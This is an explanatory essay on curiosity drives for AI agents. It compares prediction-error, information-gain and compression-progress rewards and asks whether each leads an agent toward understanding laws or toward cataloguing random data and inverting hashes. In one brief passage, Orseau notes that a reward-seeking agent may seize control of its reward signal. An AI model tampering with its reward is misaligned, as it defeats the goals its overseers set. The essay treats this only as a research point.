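# Would a curious AI seek understanding or arbitrary information?

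## What a curiosity drive is and what it could reward

A curiosity drive is a motive to learn for its own sake, rather than because the knowledge will be useful. People and many animals have one. Designers of artificial agents have tried to build one since 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning program for the errors in its own predictions. Elon Musk has since suggested making advanced AI maximally curious. What such an agent would spend its time on depends on what its drive rewards. It might look for explanations that make sense of the world, or it might collect any information that is new to it, however arbitrary.

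Two imaginary agents with the same computing budget illustrate the difference between understanding and arbitrary information. One watches the planets and works out the law of gravitation, which gives a planet's acceleration toward the sun from its distance. With this law and the sun's mass, the agent can calculate a planet's whole path in its orbital plane from four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The other agent uses its budget to memorise a table of random digits. No digit helps predict any other, so the agent knows only the digits it has stored.

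The digit agent is plausible. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on random strings. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that training sets). A network with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for about 7.5 million random decimal digits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels and a much lower figure of about 0.78 bits per parameter, so the number depends heavily on the set-up. In both experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the size of the network.

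Morris and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information a model can hold. Unintended memorization is information about the particular data the model saw, and generalization is information about the process that produced the data. The digit agent has only memorized, while the gravitation agent has generalized. Both have learned something, and the digit agent may well have learned more bits, since the law of gravitation fits on one line. Which agent's learning would a curiosity drive reward?

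### Learning as an end and learning as a means

An agent with no curiosity drive still has reasons to learn. The value of a piece of information is how much the agent can expect it to help with its other goals. Suppose that one of two sealed boxes holds 100 coins, the other is empty, and the agent may open only one. If it guesses, it can expect 50 coins on average. If somebody tells it which box is full, it gets 100, so the tip is worth 50 coins. A tip about which box has the older lid may contain just as much information but is worth nothing. By this standard, the law of gravitation is valuable to anyone who launches spacecraft, and the random digits are worthless unless they happen to be the combination to a safe.

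*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a superintelligent AI would most likely learn in this way, as a means. The essay considers the objection that some discoveries pay off in ways nobody could have calculated, as when a person pokes at an odd patch of dirt for no reason and finds buried treasure. It replies that a mind can notice this pattern and set aside time to check anomalies without taking any delight in it. Such a mind could always look into a strange squawking in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured soil only when digging is easy. An AI that started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with this more efficient calculation. The essay allows for exceptions, since language models may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their final values, as humans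 did.

The puzzle about the two agents concerns those exceptions, the AIs that value learning as an end. An agent that learns only as a means can use its other goals to choose between the law and the digits. If learning is the goal, the choice depends on which one the curiosity drive rewards more.

### Intrinsic reward and the screen of static

Most artificial curiosity comes from reinforcement learning, a method that trains an agent by trial and error to take the actions that bring it the most reward. The reward usually comes from outside the agent, like the score in a video game. An intrinsic reward is one the agent gives itself for learning or novelty. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with only intrinsic rewards in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games. The reward was the agent's error in predicting what would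 happen next. In one version, the agents beat random play in 75% of the Atari games without being trained on the score, and an agent in Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suspect this worked partly because game designers lay out their worlds so that looking for new things leads to progress.

Rewarding prediction error has a well-known defect, the noisy-TV problem. The reward is large when the agent's model gave a low probability to what happened. If events are random, even an agent with a perfect model of the odds keeps collecting reward, and it collects most where events are most random. Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent switch it to a random channel. The television drastically slowed the agents' progress toward the goal, though some eventually reached it. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) found a stronger effect in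 *Curiosity-Critic*. Half of their grid world showed patterns that stayed the same from visit to visit, and the other half showed new static each time. By step 15,000 of 35,000, the prediction-error agent had practically stopped visiting the stable half, and it finished with no more knowledge of that half than an untrained network. In the terms of *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), watching the television earns curiosity reward but adds nothing to the value of information.

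The solution starts by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows at first how often a bent coin lands heads, but a few thousand tosses will settle that to within a percent or two. This uncertainty is reducible, or epistemic. The result of the next toss stays uncertain however many tosses the agent has seen, and that uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatoric. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate how much error will remain once learning has finished, and they reward the agent only for error above that amount. Their agent spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the stable half of the grid, compared with 42.6% for an agent moving at random. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) similarly rewards improvement in the agent's model, because static produces no improvement. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to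 Schmidhuber's own work of 1991.

In practice, recognising static is still hard. One popular approach has the agent predict only a learned summary of what it sees, meant to leave out the noise. According to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), no one yet knows how to train such a summary to leave out noise reliably, and noise that the agent triggers itself, such as by pressing a button on a remote control, is especially difficult.

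An agent that can recognise noise may still seek it out if its reward is wrong. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice. It can find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which a display goes dark, or it can skip the answer and keep the display, which responds to button presses partly at random. The agent knows the display's exact odds from the beginning, so it can learn nothing from watching it. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the agent is rewarded for surprise, its only optimal policy is still to skip the answer and keep the display.

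From here on, we assume an agent that can recognise static as static, and a drive that rewards it only for uncertainty it can reduce. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, compare the main proposals for such a drive. These include information gain, which measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs, and compression progress, which measures how much learning shortens the agent's description of its data. These drives would not keep the agent watching the television, but they would not necessarily lead it to choose the law of gravitation over the digits. For example, the patterns in the stable half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid are shifted copies of a single string of 200 random bits, so there was nothing in it to understand apart from the shifts. The agent that escaped the static went on to memorise a random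 string, which counted as success in the experiment.

### Bits, programs and kinds of noise

Comparing drives requires a way to measure information, and the usual unit is the bit. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so heads on a fair coin carries one bit and a particular face of an eight-sided die carries three. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

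A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a random decimal digit has about 3.32 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits per toss, because its tosses are rarely surprising.

Entropy is defined for a source of data with known odds. For a single string, the corresponding measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million characters of alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. So do the first million digits of π, although they look patternless. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every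 string. An agent can show that its data are simple by finding a short program for them, but if it finds none, it cannot in general conclude that none exists.

Random data can be fresh or fixed. Fresh noise is generated anew each time an agent looks, like the static on an untuned television, so nothing the agent learns from one look helps it predict the next. Fixed noise stays the same, like a printed table of random digits. Both may have the same entropy per digit, but an agent that has read page 40 of the table can recite it tomorrow, so its uncertainty about the table was reducible. A drive that rewards reducing uncertainty would therefore reward memorizing the table, just as it would reward learning the orbits of the planets.

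Cryptography has harder examples. A hash function is a fixed, public recipe that scrambles any input into an output of set length. It is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A crude version squares a four-digit number and keeps the middle four digits, so 4271, whose square is 18,241,441, becomes 2414. Finding an input that produces a given output is called hash inversion. For the crude version, this takes at most ten thousand guesses. For a well-designed hash with a 256-bit output, it takes on the order of 10⁷⁷, unless the searcher already knows that the input comes from a short list. Each inversion gives a true answer that doesn't help with the next hash.

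A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. For example, shifting every letter three places turns CAT into FDW. The key is the number three, and someone without it only has to try the 25 possible shifts. A modern cipher with a 256-bit key has far too many possible keys to try.

The same cipher can produce pseudorandom data. Suppose we encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under one key and string the results together until they fill a gigabyte. The Kolmogorov complexity of those eight billion bits is tiny, since a short program and the key reproduce them all. But if the cipher is sound, no feasible computation can tell them from eight billion coin tosses without the key. Herrmann and Schmidhuber put a time limit on the program in one version of the measure, but the complexity stays tiny because the generating program runs fast. Finding the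 key is infeasible, and neither version counts the computation that the search would take.

### Three working tests of understanding

To tell whether a drive leads to understanding, we need a way to recognise understanding in an agent that may be nothing like a person. We can use three tests.

*Explaining much with little.* *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) describes the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's view that a thinker understands a subject better when they can generate more information about it from the same amount of memorised information. The gravitation agent generates whole orbits from a formula and a few numbers, while the digit agent can reproduce only the digits it memorised.

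*Handling new cases.* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen before. Similarly, the gravitation agent can handle a newly discovered planet without special difficulty, but nothing the digit agent has learned helps it with a new page of random digits.

A curiosity drive could reward an AI for answering what-if questions, such as how the Earth would move if the sun were twice as heavy. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) treats the ability to answer such questions as a key indicator of scientific understanding. Researchers already put them to language models. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) presents 220 of them, including 113 about scientific and technical mechanisms, and grades both the chain of causes in each answer and the final explanation.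 There is hardly a what-if question to ask about a table of random digits, because changing one digit would not change the others.

An agent can predict very well and still fail these tests. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, describes a transformer that predicted the paths of planets almost perfectly. When the researchers trained it further to state the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that differed between portions of the data. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that what a transformer learns depends heavily on how many past positions it is given. With a long record, their transformers fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When restricted to the last few positions, they came to represent the forces, as in Newton's theory. An ellipse describes one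 orbit compactly, but it can't be used to work out how the orbit would change if the sun were heavier. A drive that rewards only accurate prediction will still reward both networks equally, as long as they predict the same orbits equally well.

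## Information gain: why it pays for catalogued noise and inverted hashes

Information gain measures learning by how far an observation moves an agent's beliefs. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis it is considering. After an observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the observation well gain at the expense of the others. The updated probabilities are the posterior. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the posterior from the prior:

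information gain = Σ posterior × log₂(posterior ÷ prior)

The sum runs over the hypotheses. Suppose there are four equally likely suspects, and an alibi clears two of them. The probability of each remaining suspect rises from 1/4 to 1/2, contributing ½ × log₂ 2 to the sum, so the gain is 1 bit. A conclusive fingerprint would instead have raised one suspect's probability from 1/4 to 1, a gain of 2 bits. News that leaves all four probabilities unchanged has a gain of zero, however surprising it is.

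An agent that is choosing what to look at needs an estimate before it sees the result, so it averages the gain over everything it might observe. As Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, show, this average equals the mutual information between the hypotheses and the observation, which is a difference between two entropies:

expected information gain = entropy of the observation − average entropy left for someone who knows the true hypothesis

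The entropy of the observation covers everything the agent can't predict. Subtracting what even a fully informed observer couldn't predict leaves the reducible uncertainty.

If the agent knows that a coin is fair, a toss has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it irreducible, so the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Now suppose the agent doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. It still predicts heads with probability ½, so the entropy is again 1 bit. But many of the possible coins are lopsided, so someone who knew the bias would face only 0.72 bits of entropy on average. The expected gain from the first toss is therefore about 0.28 bits. It falls to about 0.20 for the second and keeps falling after that. Sun and colleagues note that the total gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses. The agent gains about 4.4 bits from a thousand tosses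 and about 9.4 from a million.

A screen of static is like the fair coin. Once the agent knows the odds for each pixel, it gets no more reward for watching, so information gain avoids the noisy-TV problem.

Rewarding an agent for its information gain at each step can overstate how much it has learned. Each gain is zero or more, even when a later observation pushes beliefs back toward where they began. Sun and colleagues simulated 1,000 draws from a source with three outcomes. The running sum of single-step gains rose steadily, while the distance between the current beliefs and the original ones went up and down, and the two figures ended up far apart. An agent rewarded for every revision can therefore collect some reward for changing its mind and changing it back. The discrepancy disappears in expectation, because the expected gains of successive steps add up exactly to the expected gain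 of the whole sequence, so an agent that plans by expected gain is aiming at real learning.

### Ten bits for a law, a billion for a disk

Suppose the gravitation agent has narrowed the possible laws to 1,024 candidates, all equally likely. When its observations identify the true law, that law's probability rises from 1/1,024 to 1. The gain is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

The digit agent has a disk that holds a billion fixed random bits. It initially gives each bit a probability of ½ of being a 1, so it gains one bit of information by reading it. Reading the whole disk gains it a billion bits, a hundred million times as much as the law, and takes about a second on an ordinary hard drive.

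The choice of 1,024 candidates hardly affects the comparison. With a million times as many, learning the law would yield about 30 bits instead of 10. More generally, an agent can't expect to gain more bits about a subject than the entropy of its initial beliefs about it, and that entropy is never more than the average length of a description that singles out the truth. If the laws of nature filled a thousand pages, with 2,000 characters to a page and 8 bits to a character, they would take up 16 million bits, so learning all of them from scratch would yield at most about a sixtieth of what the disk does.

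Sun and colleagues imagine an endless row of gambling machines, where the *n*th machine has *n* possible outcomes. Each machine favours a few outcomes, but the agent doesn't know which. The expected gain from the first pull grows with the logarithm of *n*. By their formula, it is about 18 bits for a machine with a million outcomes, against 0.28 for the first toss of the unknown coin. An agent looking for the largest immediate gain will always choose the machine with the most outcomes among those it can reach. Sun and colleagues use the example to show that the value of exploring can become infinite unless something limits the total information in the environment, or how fast the available amount grows. The example also illustrates the problem with the disk, because the reward rises with the number of possible answers, whatever they are about.

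Information gain can even count against an explanation. Suppose each of the 1,024 candidate laws fixes the dates of the next ten thousand eclipses. An agent that can work out all the consequences of a law will know every date once it knows the law, for a total gain of 10 bits. Now replace the eclipses with ten thousand unrelated events, each equally likely to fall on any day of the year. Each date then adds about 8.5 bits, for a total of about 85,000. The eclipse dates add so little because one law accounts for them all. Explaining much with little is one of our tests of understanding, but here it leaves the agent less information to gain.

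A far-sighted agent might still prefer to learn laws, because laws help it collect data. Optics leads to telescopes, and solid-state physics leads to better disks and faster ways to read them. An agent that planned over centuries would probably learn a great deal of physics before it did much cataloguing. But it would learn physics only as a means, and would have little reason to look for the next theory once it no longer expected that theory to help it collect bits faster.

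The information gain from the disk also runs out, since reading it a second time adds nothing new. But the world has plenty of other lasting detail the agent can move on to, such as the scratches on every stone and the exact shape of every grain of sand.

### What the beliefs are about

All of this assumes that the agent has beliefs about the contents of the disk. Information gain is always about something, and the designer has to specify what. In a simple case from Sun and colleagues, the agent's predictions depend on an unknown number only through its sign, so the agent can learn whether the number is positive or negative but nothing else about it.

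The same choice determines how much the agent learns by reading the disk. If the hypotheses concern only the laws of nature, the disk's contents are as irrelevant as static, because every law predicts them equally badly. If the hypotheses also cover the lasting state of the world, each possible content of the disk is a separate hypothesis, and reading the disk rules out all but one. If a designer also included everything that ever happens, the agent would have beliefs about what the television showed at noon, and watching the static at that time would settle them.

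| What the hypotheses cover | Settling the law | Reading the disk | Watching a billion bits of static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws only | 10 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Laws and the lasting state of the world | 10 bits | 1 billion bits | 0 |
| Laws and the whole history of the world | 10 bits | 1 billion bits | 1 billion bits |

The formula is the same in every row, so information gain excludes noise only when the agent's hypotheses leave the noise out.

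If the designer chooses the top row, the agent will have beliefs only about laws, but much of what we want to understand consists of particular facts. The agent would get no reward for discovering that an asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago, for working out which gene causes a disease, or for measuring the mass of the sun, which the gravitation agent needs before it can calculate an orbit. If the designer adds the masses of objects to the list, the agent gets reward for measuring the sun's mass, but also for weighing every pebble on a beach. Some particular facts matter a great deal to understanding and most hardly matter, but the measure has no term for the difference.

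The choice is harder still with neural networks, because they don't store laws and facts separately. If the hypotheses are settings of a network's parameters, anything the parameters can store counts as information gain, and the transformers that Morris and colleagues studied stored millions of random bits.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention a version of information gain that measures how an object changes the agent's predictions of data it already has. This looks more promising, because a new page of random digits doesn't change any prediction about the old pages, whereas a law of gravitation changes the predictions for every planet on record. They also observe that information gain usually leaves out the length of the model. An agent that has read the disk needs a billion more bits to write down what it believes, and ordinary information gain doesn't count them.

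### Knowledge-seeking agents

The most thorough mathematical work on this kind of curiosity concerns agents with unlimited computing power. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, so it needs no teacher or outside reward. Orseau developed it from AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward while considering every computable environment it might be in.

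The knowledge-seeking agents keep AIXI's beliefs and replace its reward. Each hypothesis is an environment, meaning a program that produces observations in response to the agent's actions. An environment whose Kolmogorov complexity is K gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so every extra bit of program halves the weight. The agent's overall prediction, written ξ, is the weighted average of the predictions of all the environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, set out two agents of this type. The entropy-seeking agent, from Orseau's early work, maximises the expected value of

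−log₂ ξ(observations)

The information-seeking agent, which followed in 2013, maximises the expected value of

log₂ [ν(observations) ÷ ξ(observations)]

where ν is the true environment, averaged over the agent's beliefs about which environment that is. This is the expected information gain again, with whole environments as the hypotheses. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, an online guide to these agents, describes the reward as a change in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about its environment.

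Once an agent watching a screen of static knows that the screen is random, both ν and ξ give each new bit a probability of ½. The entropy-seeking agent then gets a reward of 1 bit for every bit it watches, forever, while the information-seeking agent gets log₂ 1, which is zero. Orseau acknowledged in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that his 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and might stare at a detuned television forever.

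*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that the newer agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids inescapable traps. A trap may attract an agent that wants good predictions, since a place where every action has the same result is perfectly predictable. The information-seeking agent stays away because it would have nothing left to learn there.

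Leike and Hutter also report that in deterministic computable environments, both agents are asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of their actions approaches the best possible. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it can settle into a habit and never find out what other actions would have led to.

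Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge has another advantage over reward, which is that an agent can't fake it. An agent that wants reward may take control of its reward signal, but one that wants knowledge gains nothing by feeding itself data, because it already knows what the data will be. This holds for an agent that knows everything that follows from its choices, as these ideal agents do.

If the information-seeking agent's hypotheses are all deterministic, the two definitions coincide, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A deterministic environment gives its own observations a probability of 1, so the ν in the formula drops out and the agent gains −log₂ ξ, its full surprise. Every possible content of the disk belongs to a different environment, so once the agent has ruled out simple patterns such as all zeros, it gains about one bit of information for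 each bit it reads. The convergence result also suggests that the agent would read random data. An agent that can predict what any action would show must be able to predict the digits on page 40 of a random number table, which it can do only after reading that page.

The answer is less obvious if the hypotheses include random environments. One such environment tosses a coin the first time the agent reads each position on the disk, then keeps the result. The agent can't distinguish this from a disk whose bits were there all along. This environment is a single hypothesis with a short program, so an agent that was certain of it would count the disk's contents as stored noise and learn nothing from them.

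But the agent won't be certain of it. Each particular disk of a billion random bits has a tiny prior weight, but there are 2 to the power of a billion such disks, and their combined weight need not be small. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 30% to the bits having been there from the start, with every content equally likely, and 70% to the coin-tossing program. The entropy of the next bit is 1, and someone who knew the true environment would still have 0.7 bits of uncertainty on average, so the next bit yields 0.3 bits of information gain. Reading on doesn't change these odds, because both hypotheses make the same prediction at every step. The whole disk therefore yields 300 million bits, still vastly more than the law. The percentage depends on the programming language in which the agent measures the length of its hypotheses, and the proof that the agent ignores noise doesn't determine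 it.

The convergence results also reveal little about the order in which the agent learns, because they describe where it ends up after unlimited time. An agent that reads every disk on Earth before it looks through a telescope may converge just as surely as one that starts with astronomy. Orseau tentatively expected the newer agent to divide its time, leaving a source of information and returning to it later.

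Nobody can build any of these agents exactly as defined. Leike and Hutter prove that near-optimal versions are limit computable, meaning a program could keep revising its answer and would eventually settle on a good one, but nobody could tell when it had. The method of Sun and colleagues can run on a computer when there are few possible actions and observations, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent plans ahead. With four actions and ten possible observations per step, planning ten steps ahead means checking about 10¹⁶ sequences.

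### Learning Progress Monitoring

Practical systems therefore estimate information gain indirectly. One such method is Learning Progress Monitoring, the improvement-based reward from *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. A neural network predicts the next observation, and the agent updates it at regular intervals. The agent measures the network's error as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual observation, and takes the logarithm. A second network estimates how large the error would have been before the latest update. The reward is the difference:

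reward = expected log error before the update − log error after the update

Suppose an update lowers the error for one corner of a maze from 0.04 to 0.01. With natural logarithms, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the error for a screen of static stays at 0.08, the reward is ln 1, which is zero, even though this error is larger than the maze's. Because of the logarithm, halving a small error gives the same reward as halving a large one.

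The second network is there because comparing the old and new versions directly is unreliable. On a single observation, the old version may do better by luck, which would make the reward negative even though the agent had learned something. Comparing the new error with an average avoids this.

The method's reward is only partly linked to information gain. The researchers assume that the probability of the data depends on the model only through its squared error. They prove that the reward is then at least the information gain divided by a positive constant, and that the reward is zero exactly when the gain is zero, provided that different errors always imply different probabilities. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem does not prove that more gain always means more reward, because an observation with less gain could still earn a larger reward without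 violating the lower bound. The bound also loosens as data accumulate, because in their main case the constant is half the number of data points.

The experiments show that Learning Progress Monitoring resists distraction by random noise. One experiment uses a three-room maze with 2,176 places agents can reach. In one condition, a wall in the middle room shows new random pixels at every step. In another, standing idle replaces the agent's view with a random photograph. Averaged over these two conditions and a third without noise, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring reached about 1,348 places, 95 more than with the next best method. In the maze without noise, a method that rewards agents for reaching places far from those they have already seen did slightly better.

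In MountainCar, a simple simulation of a car in a valley, the researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. They then added a control that freezes the car and shows random numbers instead of its true state.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
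| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Distance from earlier observations, measured in time | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Error in imitating a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Novelty scaled by model uncertainty | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Prediction error on features the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

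Four of the six rivals covered more ground than Learning Progress Monitoring when there was no noise, so its advantage is that it loses little coverage when noise is added. Even with noise, its lead over the runner-up is uncertain, because the averages are six percentage points apart, each comes from five runs, and the results for Learning Progress Monitoring varied by about 15 points from run to run.

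The noise in all of these tests keeps changing. The pixels on the wall and the random numbers in MountainCar change at every step, and the photographs are drawn at random from a fixed collection. The results are therefore not evidence about whether an agent would catalogue fixed noise. If the wall had shown one unchanging random pattern, the network could have memorized it. Its error would have fallen with each update, and the agent would have earned reward until it knew the pattern. Bhaskara and Wang's agent did much the same with its random string.

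### Inverted hashes

So far the agent has learned by observing the world, but it could also learn by calculating. Someone who hasn't checked whether 1,027 is prime is uncertain about it, although the answer (it isn't, since 13 × 79 = 1,027) follows from arithmetic they already know. Does settling a question like this count as information gain?

Information gain does not reward an ideal agent for inverting a hash. Such an agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it has no uncertainty about the results of calculations. When it sees the output of a public hash function, it immediately knows which inputs would produce that output. Searching for them would not change its beliefs, so the information gain is zero.

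A real agent has limited time and memory, so it has to treat the results of long calculations as unknown. It can assign them probabilities, as it would for the bits on an unread disk, so the formula for information gain applies to them too. Suppose somebody picks one of 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible inputs at random and publishes only its hash. If the hash function is sound, the agent can do no better than try the inputs one after another, which takes about 550 billion trials on average and 1.1 trillion at worst. A processor that tests a billion inputs per second would finish in about 18 minutes at most. The probability of the correct input rises from 1 in 2⁴⁰ to 1, so the agent gains 40 bits.

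The agent gets almost all of this reward at the end. After trying half the inputs without success, it has halved the number of candidates and gained just 1 bit. It gains the remaining 39 bits when it finds the right input.

As with any inverted hash, the answer doesn't help the agent solve the next puzzle. The agent could look up later answers in a table of its results, but anyone can make the table useless by adding a new label to the front of every input before hashing it. New labels are easy to make, so the supply of puzzles has no practical limit. By our tests, the agent has explained nothing and is no better at new cases.

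By the same measure, settling a famous conjecture in mathematics yields very little. A yes-or-no question has an expected gain of at most 1 bit. An agent that thought a conjecture 50% likely to be true would gain 1 bit from learning that it was, and an agent that was already 99% sure would gain about 0.015 bits. The ideas in the proof might yield more if the agent also had beliefs about those. But inverting one arbitrary hash yields at least 40 times as much information as the bare answer to a question on which mathematicians may have worked for a century.

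An agent with an unread disk at hand probably wouldn't spend its time inverting hashes. It can read 40 bits from the disk in about 40 billionths of a second, while getting as many by inverting a hash takes minutes. Inversion becomes attractive when the agent has plenty of computing power and nothing new to observe.

Even then, easier calculations yield more information. The agent doesn't know the hash of the number 7 before computing it, so if the output is 256 bits long, that single calculation gains it 256 bits, more than six times what it gets from a trillion trials at the puzzle. An agent with beliefs about every hash value would do best to hash 1, 2, 3 and so on and store the results, gaining about 280 trillion bits from the same number of calculations as the longest possible search. The puzzle is worth solving only for an agent whose beliefs cover the answer but not the hash values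 computed along the way. As with the disk, the reward depends on what the designer lets the agent have beliefs about.

Ignoring calculation altogether would be the wrong way to fix this, because mathematics and much of science consist of working out consequences. An agent that has just learned the law of gravitation still has to calculate when the next eclipse will be, and a drive that didn't reward calculation would give it nothing for finding the answer. The trouble is that information gain rewards hash values and eclipse dates on the same terms.

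Breaking a code doesn't have to mean trying every input. The crude hash from earlier keeps the middle four digits of a four-digit number's square. If the output is 2414, the square must be 2414 with two unknown digits on either side. For each choice of the first two digits, the square lies in a range of a hundred numbers. Squares of four-digit numbers are at least 2,000 apart, so each range contains at most one, and taking a square root shows whether there is one. With 18 as the first two digits, the square root is very close to 4271, which is the answer. This method takes about a hundred square roots instead of ten thousand guesses.

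This shortcut is structural knowledge. It works for every output of the function, comes with an explanation of why the function is weak, and lets us work out what would happen if the function were different. If the function had kept the last four digits and thrown away the first four, the trick would fail, because the first four could be almost anything and the possible squares would no longer fall in a narrow range. Real ciphers can have such weaknesses too. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

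Information gain gives no extra reward for the shortcut being structural. If the agent had been choosing among 1,024 equally likely ideas for a shortcut, finding the right one would gain it 10 bits, while inverting a single output of the crude hash by guesswork gains up to 13. An agent with only one output to invert would therefore gain more by guessing. An agent that planned to invert thousands of outputs would still look for the shortcut first, since it reduces the work of each inversion by a factor of about a hundred.

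## Compression progress: rewarding the discovery of regularities

Information gain favours the disk of random digits partly because it leaves out the length of the agent's model. Schmidhuber's best-known proposal for a curiosity drive counts that length too.

Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes an agent that keeps a complete record of its actions and observations. A learning program, the compressor, looks for shorter ways to encode the record without losing any of it. Whenever it finds one, the agent gets an intrinsic reward proportional to the number of bits saved. A reinforcement learning algorithm then chooses the actions that should save the most bits in future. Storing the complete record may be feasible, since Schmidhuber estimates that half the storage capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second.

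Compressing data is closely related to predicting them, because a compressor needs about −log₂ *p* bits to store an event to which it gave a probability of *p*. In *Artificial Curiosity for Autonomous Space Exploration*, Graziano, Glasmachers and colleagues imagine a rover that records the temperature on a planet's surface every minute. It can leave out the time of each reading, since the starting time and the reading's position in the list already determine it. It can also store the typical daily temperature curve once and record only how far each reading departs from it. To do so, it has to learn how the temperature usually changes over a day, which also lets it predict tomorrow's temperatures.

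The reward compares two lengths:

compression progress = length of the record with the old compressor − length of the same record with the new one

Each length includes both the compressor's model of the data and the errors the model leaves. Both compressors must compress the same record, because otherwise the agent would lose reward whenever a new observation lengthened the record. In one version, Schmidhuber adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so doubling a program's speed is worth as much as shortening it by one bit.

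### A law, a table and a hash

Suppose an agent has made ten thousand observations and needs 20 bits to record each one, for a total of 200,000 bits. It then discovers a law that takes 500 bits to state. Using the law's predictions, the agent needs only 3 bits per observation to record the errors. The new total is 500 + 10,000 × 3 = 30,500 bits, so the reward is 169,500 bits.

The law saves 17 bits per observation and therefore needs 30 observations to make up for its own length. With only 20 observations, it would have lengthened the record from 400 bits to 560. The agent also has reason to avoid needless complications, because a correction that adds another 300 bits to the law has to save more than 0.03 bits per observation on average to shorten the record. Schmidhuber counts Einstein's general relativity as a correction that was worth its length, because it compactly explained many deviations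 from Newton's predictions.

Now suppose the ten thousand observations are a fixed table of random 20-bit numbers. The agent can memorize the table and then predict every number perfectly, leaving no errors to record. But storing the numbers adds 200,000 bits to its model, so the total is unchanged and the reward is zero. For the same reason, the agent gets no reward for the billion random bits on the disk.

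Inverting a hash can be just as unrewarding. Suppose the record contains a 256-bit hash output and the agent, after an enormous search, finds a 256-bit input that produces it. Replacing the output with the input and an instruction to hash it would make the record slightly longer. Hashing 1, 2, 3 and so on could yield trillions of bits of information gain, but it earns no compression reward either, because a compressor that contains the hash function can already write all the results as "the hashes of 1, 2, 3 and so on". Finding a short input does earn reward, since replacing the 256-bit output with a 40-bit input would save about 200 bits. This leads to the objection that an agent could earn reward from made-up secrets, which Looks (2010) credits to Rayhawk in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*.

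Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare compression progress with information gain and with learning progress, which is improvement on some chosen objective such as prediction error. They regard the three as closely related, though none includes the others. For the law and the table, they give very different results:

| Measure | Discovering the law | Memorising the table |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 500 bits | 200,000 bits |
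| Learning progress (bits of error removed) | 170,000 bits | 200,000 bits |
| Compression progress | 169,500 bits | 0 |

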